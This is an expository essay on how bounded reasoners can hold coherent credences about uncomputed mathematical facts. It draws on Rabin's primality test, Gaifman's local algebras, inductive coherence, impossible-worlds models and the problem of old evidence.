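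A prime has no witnesses, but Rabin proves that for every composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the numbers from 1 to n − 1 are witnesses. The survey *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* gives an equivalent bound for odd numbers above 9 and traces the algorithm to M. Artjuhov's work in the 1960s. Some composites come very close to the limit, such as 652,969,351 (271 × 811 × 2,971), for which the share of witnesses is 0.7513.

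The test is simple for N because N − 1 is twice an odd number, so the exponent can be halved only once. A base b fails to be a witness exactly when b^((N−1)/2) leaves a remainder of 1 or N − 1 when divided by N. Repeated squaring, with each product reduced to its remainder, finds this value in fewer than 800 multiplications. A computer can do this easily, whereas the schoolbook method would require about 10^58 divisions.

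To run the test, one picks a base at random and checks whether it is a witness. If it is, N is composite. If it isn't, N has passed once, and one can repeat the test with another base. Passing any number of times doesn't prove that N is prime.

### What ten passes are worth

If N were composite, it would have a chance of at most 1/4 of passing each test. The bases are chosen independently, so its chance of passing k tests would be at most 4^−k. If N is prime, it is certain to pass them all. Gaifman combines these facts with a prior credence p that N is prime, using Bayes' theorem:

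P(prime given k passes) = p / (p + (1 − p) × P(k passes given composite)) ≥ p / (p + (1 − p) × 4^−k).

Each pass multiplies the odds that N is prime by at least 4. Gaifman's calculation uses a prior of 1/1000, or odds of 1 to 999, and ten passes. The passes multiply the odds by at least 4^10 = 1,048,576, which raises them to at least about 1,050 to 1, a credence of more than 1 − 2^−10. With a prior of 1/63, the odds rise from 1 to 62 to at least about 17,000 to 1. The table shows the smallest credence that the theorem allows for three priors.

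| Passes | Prior 1/1000 | Prior 1/277 | Prior 1/63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 0.506 | 0.788 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.99905 | 0.99974 | 0.99994 |

The figure 4^−k bounds a *likelihood*, the probability that N passes k tests if it is composite. Someone who wants to bet on N needs a *posterior*, the probability that N is composite given the passes. People often confuse the two by calling 4^−k the chance of error. After ten passes, that reading puts the chance that N is composite below one in a million, whereas the calculation with a prior of 1/63 leaves a chance of up to one in 17,000. After one pass, it makes N at least 75% likely to be prime, when with the same prior the theorem by itself supports only about 6%.

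Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, call the inference from the likelihood to the posterior fallacious and point out that the posterior probability that a passing number is composite can even be close to 1. To get composites that pass a test nearly a quarter of the time, they multiply 12m + 7 by 24m + 13 whenever both are prime, as in 79,003 = 199 × 397. Suppose a drawer contains a billion such composites and one prime. If every number is tested ten times, the prime and up to about 950 composites will pass every test, so a number drawn at random that passes all ten is still almost certainly composite.

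However, Beauchemin and colleagues show that if a number is drawn at random from all those of a given length, and that length is great enough, the chance that it is composite after k passes really is below the popular figure of 4^−k. Their proof doesn't establish how long the numbers must be. The bound holds because most composites have far more witnesses than the theorem guarantees. For example, the composite 42,799 wrongly passes for only 880 bases, about 2% of the total. When Rabin tested composites, the first or second base he picked was always a witness.

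The odds of 17,000 to 1 are therefore a cautious minimum. Someone who also knows how most composites behave should be more confident. But they can't simply raise the average composite's chance of passing to the tenth power. As Beauchemin and colleagues explain, a composite that has passed once is probably one of the rare ones with few witnesses, so it is much more likely than average to pass again.

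With enough tests, the prior hardly matters. *Primality Testing and Jacobi Sums* describes a number as "overwhelmingly likely" to be prime after it passes a related test for 100 random values, without stating a prior. A hundred passes of Rabin's test would multiply the odds by at least 4^100, or about 10^60, which would outweigh any reasonable prior unless the reasoner had been told that the number was composite. But Rabin remarks that the theoretical chance of a composite passing even 30 tests, less than 10^−18, is small compared with the frequency of machine errors. A reasoner who allows for a faulty computer or a mistake in the program should therefore stop well short of the credence that the formula gives.

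### Where the randomness comes from

Rabin's theorem holds for every composite number, however it was chosen, because the only randomness is in the choice of bases. A prior of 1/63 requires either that the number was chosen at random or that the reasoner has no reason to treat it differently from similar numbers.

Rabin rejects the claim that a number passing 50 tests is prime with probability at least 1 − 2^−100. He calls this nonsensical because the number is either prime or not. On his reading, the procedure makes on average at most one mistake in 2^100 applications, even if people keep testing the same number.

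That is correct as a rate of mistakes per number tested, but a bettor needs the rate among numbers that pass. If someone applies ten tests to each of 63 million numbers, one million of them prime, all the primes pass, and so do up to 59 of the 62 million composites. That is fewer than one mistake per million numbers tested, but about one in 17,000 of the numbers that pass may be composite, which matches the posterior from Bayes' theorem.

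Beauchemin and colleagues consider what a person can conclude when someone hands them a number and it passes k tests. They agree with Rabin that "prime with probability 1 − 4^−k" makes no sense. They also reject the claim that someone who announces that they believe such a number is prime will be wrong at most once in 4^k announcements, because the error rate depends on how many of the numbers they receive are prime. They think a person who doesn't know where the number came from can say only that they believe it is prime and that, if they are wrong, they have seen an event with a probability of at most 4^−k.

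This conclusion is sound but does not give a price for a bet. A bettor who must name one needs a prior, and the density of primes is a better basis for it than nothing. Credences describe the reasoner, so a bettor can hold an intermediate credence even though N is either prime or not, just as with a digit of pi. Beauchemin and colleagues are right that the prior needs a justification that the theorem about witnesses can't provide.

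The bases also need to be unpredictable. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* discusses computer algebra systems that run Rabin's test with a fixed set of bases. It cites a 29-digit composite, the product of two 15-digit primes, that such a system reports as probably prime. Running the program again gives the same wrong answer because it uses the same bases.

A reasoner who draws bases at random can still see which ones came up. If the first base is 1, its pass is no evidence that N is prime, because every power of 1 is 1 and so 1 is never a witness. Similarly, if the base 2 passes, then 4 is bound to pass too, because the powers of 4 are the squares of the powers of 2. Each random draw has at most a 1/4 chance of missing a composite, but a reasoner who sees a 1 and still multiplies the odds by 4 is ignoring something they know. For most bases there is no such shortcut. The reasoner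 then doesn't know whether a particular 120-digit base is a witness against N until they do the calculation, and the figure of 1/4 is a credence about that logical fact.

### A thousand stones

Gaifman defends these credences with two parallel stories. Each involves 1,000 stones, 20 of which are wanted. In one story, a chemical test identifies the wanted stones. In the other, the wanted stones are those whose numbers are prime, and a primality test identifies them. Gaifman argues that the judgments in the two stories are either both justified or both unjustified.

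Suppose the chemical test is as good as Rabin's theorem guarantees for the primality test. Every wanted stone passes, and each of the others has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each time, however often it is tested. A stone picked at random has a 1/50 prior probability of being wanted. Testing the whole pile once would pass the 20 wanted stones and up to about 245 others, so a single pass should leave the tester doubtful. After ten passes, the odds that a stone is wanted are at least 4^10 to 49, or about 21,400 to 1.

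The calculation is the same whether the property is chemical or arithmetical. If many people played both games, picking a stone at random and keeping it if it passed ten times, they would be wrong at most about once in 21,400 successes in either game. A bettor who accepted a price in the chemical game but refused the same price in the number game would give up expected profit. The fact that a number is either prime or not doesn't justify the refusal, because a stone is also either of the wanted kind or not.

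The two stories differ in what a logically omniscient person learns by looking. Before reading the number, even this person has a credence of 1/50 that it is prime, because they don't know which number it is. This uncertainty is empirical, and coherence permits it. Once they read the number, they know whether it is prime without any test, but looking at a stone wouldn't tell them its chemistry. The stories would be parallel if the chemist had a complete description of the stone's atoms, from which the answer could be derived only by a calculation too long to carry out. The chemist's uncertainty would then be logical too.

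Gaifman's claim therefore holds for the betting prices a bounded reasoner should accept. Reading a number one can't factor is no reason to change the odds of 21,400 to 1, any more than reading an unintelligible chemical description is. But the stone example doesn't show that the resulting credences are coherent, because they stop satisfying the axioms once the reader sees the number.

The stones also give less support for a credence about N than for one about a stone picked at random, because Rabin did not pick N at random. He worked downwards from 2^400 and gave N as the largest prime below it because N passed his test and all the numbers in between failed. Someone who comes across N in his paper should be nearly sure that it is prime before running any test. But someone who made a 121-digit number by multiplying two large primes should have a credence of 0 that it is prime, even if it passes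 the test.

### Setting aside what one knows

*Total evidence* is the requirement that credences rest on everything one knows. The credence of 1/63 seems to violate it, because it is based only on the size of N and the fact that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide N. The reasoner also knows exactly which number N is, and that knowledge, together with the axioms of arithmetic, determines whether N is prime.

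Ignoring a number's description can be a plain mistake. Consider 2^400 − 225, which is about the same size as N and is also odd and not divisible by 3, 5 or 7. The calculation that gave 1/63 for N gives 1/63 here too. But 2^400 is the square of 2^200 and 225 is the square of 15, so

2^400 − 225 = (2^200 − 15) × (2^200 + 15),

and the number is composite. Anyone who remembers how to factor a difference of two squares can see this in a few seconds. A credence of 1/63 would be as unreasonable as the credence of 1/4 that 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7.

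The same shortcut does not work for N, since 593 is not a square. Someone who looks for such patterns and finds none has at least taken the description into account as far as they can. This suggests a weaker requirement, that bounded reasoners use everything whose bearing on the question they can work out with the computation available to them. Under this requirement, a credence of 1/63 is acceptable for N but not for 2^400 − 225.

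The computations a reasoner can carry out change over time. Rabin wrote that the earlier general methods ran into numbers they couldn't test at around 65 digits. A few years later, Cohen and Lenstra reported in *Implementation of a new primality test* that they could routinely prove the primality of primes of up to 213 digits within about ten minutes. Anyone with their program and a suitable computer could then easily produce a proof for a 121-digit number like N, and a laptop can now do so almost at once. The description of N always determined whether it was prime, but reasoners now have little excuse for not working out the answer.

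The full requirement of total evidence makes no allowance for the time and effort that reasoning takes. Someone who must bet within a second on whether N is prime violates it as much as someone who has a week and doesn't bother to check. Gaifman accommodates the hurried bettor by applying the probability axioms only within a *local algebra*, a limited collection of sentences that the reasoner is considering. The reasoner still knows which number N is, but the proof that would connect this knowledge to the answer is not in the collection.

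### The Statistician's Stooge

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) press the objection from total evidence in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* They use I. J. Good's *Statistician's Stooge*, an assistant who knows details of an experiment that the statistician does not. In their example, the Stooge finds the sixth decimal of π by using random points in a circle to estimate 2/π.

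A circle of radius 1 has area π, and a square with its corners on the circle has area 2, so a point chosen at random in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π, about 0.637. If the Stooge reports only how many points landed in the square, the statistician can treat this probability as an ordinary unknown proportion, starting with credence spread over all values from 0 to 1 and updating it by Bayes' theorem as the reports arrive. Their credence becomes concentrated near 0.637, and dividing 2 by the estimated proportion gives a value for π.

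The statistician reaches a well-founded opinion about a digit of pi without violating the probability axioms. They seem to have learned a mathematical fact through ordinary conditioning, which a coherent reasoner should be unable to do.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane object that the procedure violates the principle of total evidence, because it works only if the statistician sets aside the fact that the proportion equals 2/π. Once the statistician takes that fact into account, coherence requires certainty about the proportion's exact value, and no report about random points could change their credence. The procedure therefore doesn't show how someone can be both coherent and uncertain about pi.

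The method is also very inefficient. Pi is 3.14159265…, about 0.00000035 below 3.141593, where its sixth decimal would change from 2 to 3. The Stooge would need nearly 190 trillion points for two standard errors to fit into that distance. Razeto and Rossi used far fewer in a similar experiment, and their estimate has the wrong sixth decimal. Someone who knows that the proportion is 2/π can instead get the correct sixth decimal by adding up seven terms of the arctangent formula.

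Like the circle experiment, Rabin's test uses random draws to learn about a fixed proportion, in this case the share of bases that are not witnesses against N. This share is 1 if N is prime and at most 1/4 if N is composite. Ten draws give strong evidence because the share cannot fall between 1/4 and 1. Finding the sixth decimal of pi takes far more draws because neighbouring values of that digit correspond to proportions that differ by about two ten-millionths.

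The objection from total evidence therefore applies to primality as well. Suppose the Stooge runs ten tests on N and tells the statistician only that an odd number of about this size, not divisible by 3, 5 or 7, has passed them all. If the statistician's prior is 1/63, they can coherently offer odds of about 17,000 to 1 that it is prime. The Stooge then reveals that the number is 2^400 − 593. Coherence now requires a credence of 0 or 1, but a statistician without time for a proof still has no better odds to offer than before.

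This is a reason to doubt that bounded reasoners should follow the principle of total evidence in its full form. Knowing that the proportion is 2/π lets someone replace trillions of random points with a short sum, so ignoring it wastes useful information. By contrast, learning which number they were betting on would have been almost no use to a person in 1980 with ten minutes, unless they recognised the number. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane would still not let such a person ignore what they know, and would instead accept that the person's credences are incoherent and measure how incoherent they are.

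## Keeping credences in related claims consistent

Someone who prices a bet on one uncomputed fact usually has to price bets on related facts too, and the prices must be consistent with each other. Let prg be a program that takes a whole number as input and, if it ever stops, prints either 0 or 1. A reasoner has read its code but expects it to run for a year on input 7. Today they need credences in two claims, "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1".

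A reasoner can see at once that the program won't print both numbers, even though they may have no idea which claim is true. Suppose their credences in the two claims are 0.7 and 0.6. They will pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first claim is true, and 60 cents for the same bet on the second. At most one of these bets can win, so they spend $1.30 to collect at most $1.

Eells replied to the Dutch book argument that the bookmaker may be using a logical fact the reasoner doesn't know. That reply doesn't apply here, because this bookmaker needs to know only that the two claims exclude each other. The reasoner's credences in them should therefore sum to at most 1 before anyone runs the program. If the reasoner has also proved that prg always stops, the credences should sum to exactly 1, since a bookmaker could otherwise profit by buying both bets from the reasoner.

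*Approximate coherence* generalizes this demand. It requires that, at every stage of their thinking, a reasoner's credences roughly respect the logical relations they are already in a position to see. Full coherence requires much more, including credence 1 in whichever output the program will print. It is hard to say which relations a bounded reasoner is in a position to see.

### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

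*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) considers algorithms that revise their credences in stages, computing for longer each time. Such an algorithm is *coherent in the limit* if its credence in each sentence approaches a fixed value and these final values obey the probability axioms. The final values are the credences of a reasoner with unlimited time to think.

This standard doesn't restrict an algorithm's credences at any particular stage. An algorithm can assign credence 1 to both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" for the whole year that the program runs, and then correct them when the output appears. Its final credences would be correct, but anyone who bet according to its credences during that year would pay $2 for a pair of bets that return at most $1.

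Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss a stricter rule from earlier work by Abram Demski, which requires an algorithm at stage n to be certain of every theorem with a proof of length n or less. "The program does not print both 0 and 1" has a short proof, so the algorithm soon becomes certain of it. But the rule alone doesn't make the algorithm lower its credence in "The program prints 0" or "The program prints 1", because neither claim has a short proof or refutation.

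The proposal called *inductive coherence* applies to infinite sequences of questions. Let f be a program that prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. For each n, consider the claims that f(n) = 0, that f(n) = 1, and that f(n) is neither. Exactly one of them is true, and a simple program can write out these triples quickly even if f takes far too long to run. Inductive coherence requires that the credences held at stage n in the nth triple approach a total of 1 as n grows. Any amount by which the credences in f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 1 together exceed 1 must therefore shrink to zero.

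The same condition covers any three lists of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n), provided the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. Inductive coherence adds two smaller conditions: credence in an explicit contradiction must approach 0, and credences must converge along any quickly listed series in which each sentence provably implies the next.

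These conditions also cover equivalent claims. Let A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, … be quickly listed sentences such that each Aₙ is provably equivalent to Bₙ, though the proofs may be enormously long. Exactly one of Aₙ and "not Aₙ" is true, so their credences must approach a total of 1. The same holds for Bₙ and "not Aₙ". Subtracting one total from the other shows that the difference between the credences in Aₙ and Bₙ must approach 0. For example, let Aₙ be the claim that a certain program for pi prints a 7 at the nth place, and let Bₙ be the same claim about a different program for pi. The algorithm must eventually give Aₙ and Bₙ nearly equal credences, even at places too far along for it to reach by running either program.

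Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets all these conditions, although a single stage may take exponential time or longer. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't specify when the credences must become consistent or constrain the credence about one program's output on input 7. Inductive coherence makes credences approach 1 along any series of theorems that can be listed quickly. But if no quick program can predict f's outputs, credences of 0.5 in f(n) = 0 and 0.5 in f(n) = 1 satisfy inductive coherence no better than credences of 0.99 and 0.01.

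### Mersenne's false belief

People often hold beliefs that contradict each other without coming to much harm. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n, up to 257, for which he took 2^n − 1 to be prime. The list included 67. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

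This equation follows from the rules of multiplication, which Mersenne accepted, so his belief contradicted them. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that 2 + 2 = 5. Yet Mersenne didn't come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and he went on doing arithmetic competently.

Gaifman attributes this to the scarcity of known deductive links. To derive a contradiction from the false belief, Mersenne needed a proof that the 21-digit number was composite, and nobody had one until Édouard Lucas found one in 1876. The belief did have some known consequences. Euclid had proved that whenever 2^n − 1 is prime, 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1) is perfect, meaning that it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. So Mersenne was committed to 2^66 × (2^67 − 1) being perfect, which is also false but did not affect his everyday arithmetic.

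How isolated a false belief is depends on the methods available. In Rabin's primality test, fewer than one base in 160,000 would fail to show that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and trying one base takes about 130 multiplications of 21-digit numbers. Someone who knew that test and still bet money on Mersenne's claim that the number is prime would have a much weaker excuse than Mersenne had.

In terms of credences, Mersenne was nearly certain of a claim that coherence required him to give credence 0. But his credences were consistent across the connections he knew about. Hacking and Gaifman both build theories that require consistency only across a limited set of connections, and they limit the set in different ways.

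### Hacking's personal possibility

Hacking replaces logical possibility with *personal possibility*. A claim is personally possible for someone if they don't know it is false, so a claim about a computation normally stays possible until they disprove it. This definition handles prg(7) correctly. Once the reasoner sees that the program can't print both 0 and 1, "it prints both" stops being possible for them, and their credences in the two outputs must sum to at most 1. Each output alone remains possible until the program finishes.

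The theory also allows a person to be certain of A, and certain that A implies B, without being certain of B, because they have not yet put the two together. For example, someone might check Cole's multiplication, know that a product of two smaller whole numbers is never prime, and still for a moment have a credence of 0.3 that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Hacking allowed this deliberately. If people had to accept everything that follows by this one kind of inference from what they already accept, repeated use of it would make them close to omniscient.

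Hacking denied that the theory excuses people from reasoning altogether. He suggested that people could still be faulted if a bookmaker who knows no more than they do could make a Dutch book against them. Suppose prg always prints 0 or 1, the reasoner knows this, and the output will in fact be 1. The table shows how much two bookmakers could make from a reasoner who will buy or sell one $1 bet on each claim.

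| Credence in prg(7) = 0 | Credence in prg(7) = 1 | Sure profit for a bookmaker who knows what the reasoner knows | Profit for a bookmaker who knows the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $0 | $0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | $0.30 | $1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A bookmaker who knows the output makes as much from someone who divides their credence equally between two possible outputs, which is reasonable, as from someone who is certain of both. A bookmaker who knows only what the reasoner knows can guarantee a profit only from the person who is certain of both. Hacking's version of the argument therefore identifies the fault better than the original does.

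According to Skipper and Bjerring, Eells objected that the improved argument is too lenient, because if a reasoner hasn't noticed a conflict between their credences, the matching bookmaker hasn't either, and nobody can profit from it. Hacking's theory doesn't require people to look for such conflicts, so a person counts as rational however obvious the conflict is, as long as they haven't noticed it. For example, someone who never asked whether a program can print both 0 and 1 on the same run could be certain of both outputs.

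### Gaifman's local algebra

Gaifman instead fixes in advance which sentences the reasoner is considering and demands full consistency among those. For prg(7), the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences. Here it contains "prg(7) = 0", "prg(7) = 1" and what one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Leaving out different wordings of the same condition, there are sixteen such combinations.
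2. Allow only proofs that stay inside the set, so that every line of a proof is one of the chosen sentences. The reasoner may start from facts they accept, such as "prg(7) is not both 0 and 1". A proof that follows the program's run step by step is not allowed, because it mentions intermediate states of the computer's memory and the set contains no sentences about them.
3. Treat two sentences as equivalent if a proof of this kind leads from each to the other, and group equivalent sentences into classes.
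4. Assign credences to the classes in accordance with the usual probability axioms.

The classes form a *local algebra*, in which "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. Without any facts about the program, there are four cases: it prints only 0, only 1, both or neither. Knowing that it can't print both removes one case and reduces the sixteen classes to eight. The credences in the other three cases sum to 1, so the credences in the two outputs sum to at most 1.

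If the reasoner also accepts that the program always prints something, only two cases and four classes remain. "prg(7) = 0" is then in the same class as "not prg(7) = 1", so the credences in "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" must sum to exactly 1. The algebra doesn't force either credence to be 0 or 1.

Gaifman's restriction on the sentences in a proof can't be replaced with a simpler limit on the proof's length, because short proofs join up into long ones. Suppose the reasoner must respect every implication with a proof of at most 100 lines. A description of the computer at one step of the program implies a description of it at the next step, and the proof is short. The reasoner is certain of the starting state, so they must be certain of the state after one step, then after two, and after a trillion such inferences they must be certain of the output. Any long proof breaks up into small steps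 in this way, so a limit on length brings back full logical omniscience.

Joining proofs causes no such problem in the local algebra. If a proof from A to B and a proof from B to C both stay inside the set, so does the combined proof from A to C. The reasoner must respect every such chain, but the chain from the program's starting state to its output isn't one of them, because its intermediate steps lie outside the set.

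The weakness of this approach is that the results depend heavily on which sentences are included. The algebra permits a credence of 1/63 that 2^400 − 225 is prime if the set omits the number's factors, but the credence must be 0 if the set includes them along with the multiplication. The algebra doesn't determine which sentences someone with ten minutes to spare should include.

A small set can also be too demanding. Eells objected that a related system, proposed by Daniel Garber, requires certainty in logical truths too complex for anyone to recognise, because its sentences can be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not". Ten unrelated sentences have 2^1,024 combinations with different truth conditions. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a restricted language. This last objection is weaker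 against Gaifman, since we can read his set as the sentences a person has had time to consider, though his theory doesn't measure that time.

### What a bet on such a sentence pays

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane ask what a bet on a sentence in a local algebra pays. The standard theory describes a bet by what it pays in each possible state. If prg(7) outputs 1, then "prg(7) = 1" is true in every possible state, and a dollar bet on it pays a dollar in all of them. In the local algebra, the same bet pays a dollar in one case and nothing in another, although the second case can't occur. It is therefore unclear what someone who offers 50 cents for the bet is pricing.

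One can answer that in a year somebody will read the output and either hand over a dollar or not, and a bettor can weigh these two prospects without knowing which is impossible. This seems adequate for prg(7). It is less convincing for the 10^100th digit of pi, because nobody is likely to find the digit and settle the bet, so the price can only be hypothetical. Even for prg(7), settling the bet requires sentences that record the program's run, and the algebra used to set the price leaves those out.

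Their other question concerns someone who remembers that the seventh decimal of pi is 6 but doesn't remember the sixth. The usual ways of calculating the seventh decimal also give the sixth. If the local algebra contains such a calculation, the person should be certain of both decimals. If it doesn't, nothing in the algebra proves the seventh decimal, even though the person is certain of it.

The best defence is probably to treat the remembered digit as a premise, like an observation. The probability axioms allow credence 1 in that premise and 1/10 in each possible value of the sixth decimal. But then the boundary of the algebra no longer separates easy facts from hard ones. It also depends on what this person happens to remember, which a general theory of limited reasoning can't predict.

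### Adding impossible worlds

The main rival approach keeps all the sentences and enlarges the set of cases among which a reasoner divides their credence. Philosophers usually take these cases to be *possible worlds*, complete ways that things could be. The rival approach adds impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives multiple definitions of these, including ways things could not have been and worlds where the laws of logic fail.

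The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that a theory of belief should include worlds that look possible to a limited reasoner even though logic rules them out. He was writing about outright belief, but Skipper and Bjerring restate his idea for credences. A reasoner gives each world a weight, and their credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where the claim is true.

This explains how someone could arrive at a credence of 0.7 that prg(7) prints 0 and 0.6 that it prints 1. They might give a weight of 0.4 to a world in which the program prints only 0, 0.3 to one in which it prints only 1, and 0.3 to one in which it prints both. To make their credences consistent, they need to discard the world in which it prints both and keep the other two, even though one of those is also impossible.

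Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, describes such cases as *blatantly* and *subtly* impossible. He quotes a letter in which the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand the difference. Bjerring makes it precise by calling a world blatantly impossible if a single step of logic is enough to expose a contradiction in it. He then proves that no set of worlds can meet three conditions together:

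- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete, so that it settles every sentence one way or the other.
- None of the worlds is blatantly impossible.

His theorem concerns propositional logic, the logic of "not", "if" and similar connectives, but prg(7) illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the true output is 1, and consider a complete world in which the program prints 0. That world includes the entire run, which begins in the correct state and ends with the wrong output, so at some step the computer must move from a correct state to an incorrect one, violating the program's instructions. The world is blatantly impossible because anyone who looked at that step would see the error, but the reasoner doesn't know which of a trillion steps to look at.

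One possible solution is to allow incomplete worlds that don't describe the run at all. The cases in Gaifman's local algebra are incomplete in this way because they settle only the sentences in the chosen set. Skipper and Bjerring show that incompleteness is not enough by itself. If a world must contain every sentence that follows trivially from those it already contains, then repeating trivial steps eventually adds everything that follows, just as joining short proofs did. The local algebra avoids this only because it doesn't count trivial steps that lead outside its set.

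Some philosophers let impossible worlds violate standard logic but require them to satisfy a weaker logic. Skipper and Bjerring object that this makes reasoners omniscient about the weaker logic, which is no more realistic. Other philosophers impose no logical laws at all. A reasoner could then be more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", and the theory could not represent even simple logical ability.

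Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, raises a different problem. If a proposition is a set of worlds, then under weak assumptions about which worlds there are, most propositions have no sentence that expresses them. For example, if ten sentences can be true or false in any combination, there are 1,024 worlds and 2^1,024 sets of worlds. If all the worlds are possible, some combination of the sentences using "and", "or" and "not" picks out each set. But in lawless worlds, "A or B" can be false where A is true, so these combinations no longer pick out the right sets. The reasoner's weights then determine credences in a vast number of propositions that nobody could state or bet on.

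### Counting steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring's own solution is to accept lawless worlds and represent logical ability separately, as the number n of inference steps a reasoner can perform. Reasoning adds to each impossible world some of the sentences that follow from its contents within n steps. They prove that if B follows from A within n steps, then someone with credence x in A can reach credence of at least x in B by some n-step process. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow" in one step.

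The theorem concerns what a reasoner can achieve in a limited number of steps, not what they must already believe, so short inferences don't add up to logical omniscience. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper had already used the same strategy for outright belief.

However, their model for credences doesn't solve the problem of prg(7). Reasoning adds sentences to worlds but leaves the weights of the worlds unchanged, so it can raise the credence in a claim about the program but never lower it. The reasoner could become certain that the program doesn't print both numbers and still keep its credences of 0.7 and 0.6.

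The model would need another rule, such as discarding every world in which n steps reveal a contradiction and scaling up the remaining weights so that they total 1. Discarding the world in which the program prints both numbers leaves weights of 0.4 and 0.3, which scale up to credences of about 0.57 and 0.43.

Philosophers are still working on models of this kind. Mai (2024) develops another logic of knowledge with impossible worlds and compares it with Bjerring and Skipper's. *From Potential to Actual Knowledge* (2025) modifies the logic that combines knowledge with probability, to avoid logical omniscience and to rule out knowledge that is improbable on the knower's own evidence.

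Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that Skipper and Bjerring's theory describes what people can infer with their limited resources, while a theory of rationality should specify what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that no formal theory should require people to draw every conclusion within reach, since doing so would fill their minds with trivialities, just as nobody is obliged to collect all the evidence they could. That is reasonable for inferences in general, but someone who quotes prices for bets on both prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1 has a use for the fact that the program can't print both, and checking whether the two prices total more than a dollar takes one addition. If a theory makes even that check optional, it can't explain what is wrong with paying $1.30 for the two bets.

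## Changing a credence when an implication is proved

Related credences have to stay consistent when somebody proves one of the claims. In 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved the *twin prime conjecture*, which is the claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. The conjecture implies Zhang's theorem, because 2 is less than 70 million.

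Suppose that before the proof a mathematician had a credence of 0.90 in the conjecture and 0.95 in the weaker claim that became Zhang's theorem. There are then three cases. Both claims are true (0.90), only the weaker one is true (0.05), or both are false (0.05). The proof rules out the last case, and conditioning scales up the other two:

P(conjecture given theorem) = 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947.

The odds on the conjecture double from 9:1 to 18:1. In general, proving a consequence of a claim divides the credence in the claim by the earlier credence in the consequence, so proving a more surprising consequence raises the credence more. If the mathematician's credence in the consequence had already been 0.99, the proof would have raised their credence in the conjecture only to 0.909.

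This calculation leaves out another fact mathematicians learned in 2013, that a particular method was strong enough to prove the theorem. That fact may also be evidence about the conjecture. If the method was equally likely to succeed whether or not the conjecture is true, given that the weaker claim is true, the credence is still 0.947. If it was twice as likely to succeed when the conjecture is true, the odds rise to 36 to 1, a credence of 0.973. If it was half as likely, the odds stay at 9 to 1, a credence of 0.90. Few people could have given these likelihoods beforehand, because conditioning on a method's success requires an earlier credence that it would succeed, and most mathematicians had never thought about this method.

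The method's success could also reasonably raise the credence that somebody will prove the conjecture soon by a good deal, even if the credence in the conjecture itself barely moved.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Everyone could see that the twin prime conjecture implied Zhang's theorem, but in other cases someone has to discover the implication. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained why Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, moves slightly further each century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for more than half a century, yet Einstein's result gave him and others more confidence in the theory.

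The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that conditioning can't explain this. Let h be general relativity and e the fact about Mercury. Everyone already knew e, so its credence was 1. The credence in "h and e" therefore equaled the credence in h, which means P(h given e) = P(h). Learning "if h, then e" doesn't help either if it only rules out the case where h is true and e is false, because that case already had a credence of 0.

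Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces the difficulty to logical omniscience. An omniscient reasoner sees every consequence of a theory as soon as they consider it, so their initial credence already reflects how well the theory fits old evidence. Einstein had to discover that his theory accounted for the known fact about Mercury, and Garber argues that this discovery, rather than the fact alone, raised Einstein's confidence. He accepts that a theory built to fit a known fact gains no support when its inventor points out that it fits.

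A reasoner who discovers that h implies e could set P(e given h) to 1 and then adjust their other credences until they are coherent again. Garber rejects this method because it doesn't determine what the new credences should be. If P(e given h) was below 1, the reasoner could restore coherence by raising, lowering or keeping their credence in h. If e is old evidence, P(e given h) is already 1, so the method requires no change and doesn't explain the Mercury case.

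Garber's own system makes the implication something on which the reasoner can condition:

1. Choose the hypotheses and pieces of evidence that matter for the problem at hand.
2. For each relevant pair, add a new sentence "h implies e". It is *atomic*, which means that the probability calculation treats it as a single unit and takes no account of what h and e mean.
3. Count every combination of true and false for the atomic sentences as a possible case. Coherence then requires certainty only in sentences that are true in all these cases.
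4. Require anyone who is certain of h and of "h implies e" to be certain of e as well. In symbols, P(e given h and "h implies e") = 1, whenever this conditional credence is defined.
5. When somebody discovers that h implies e, condition on the new sentence.

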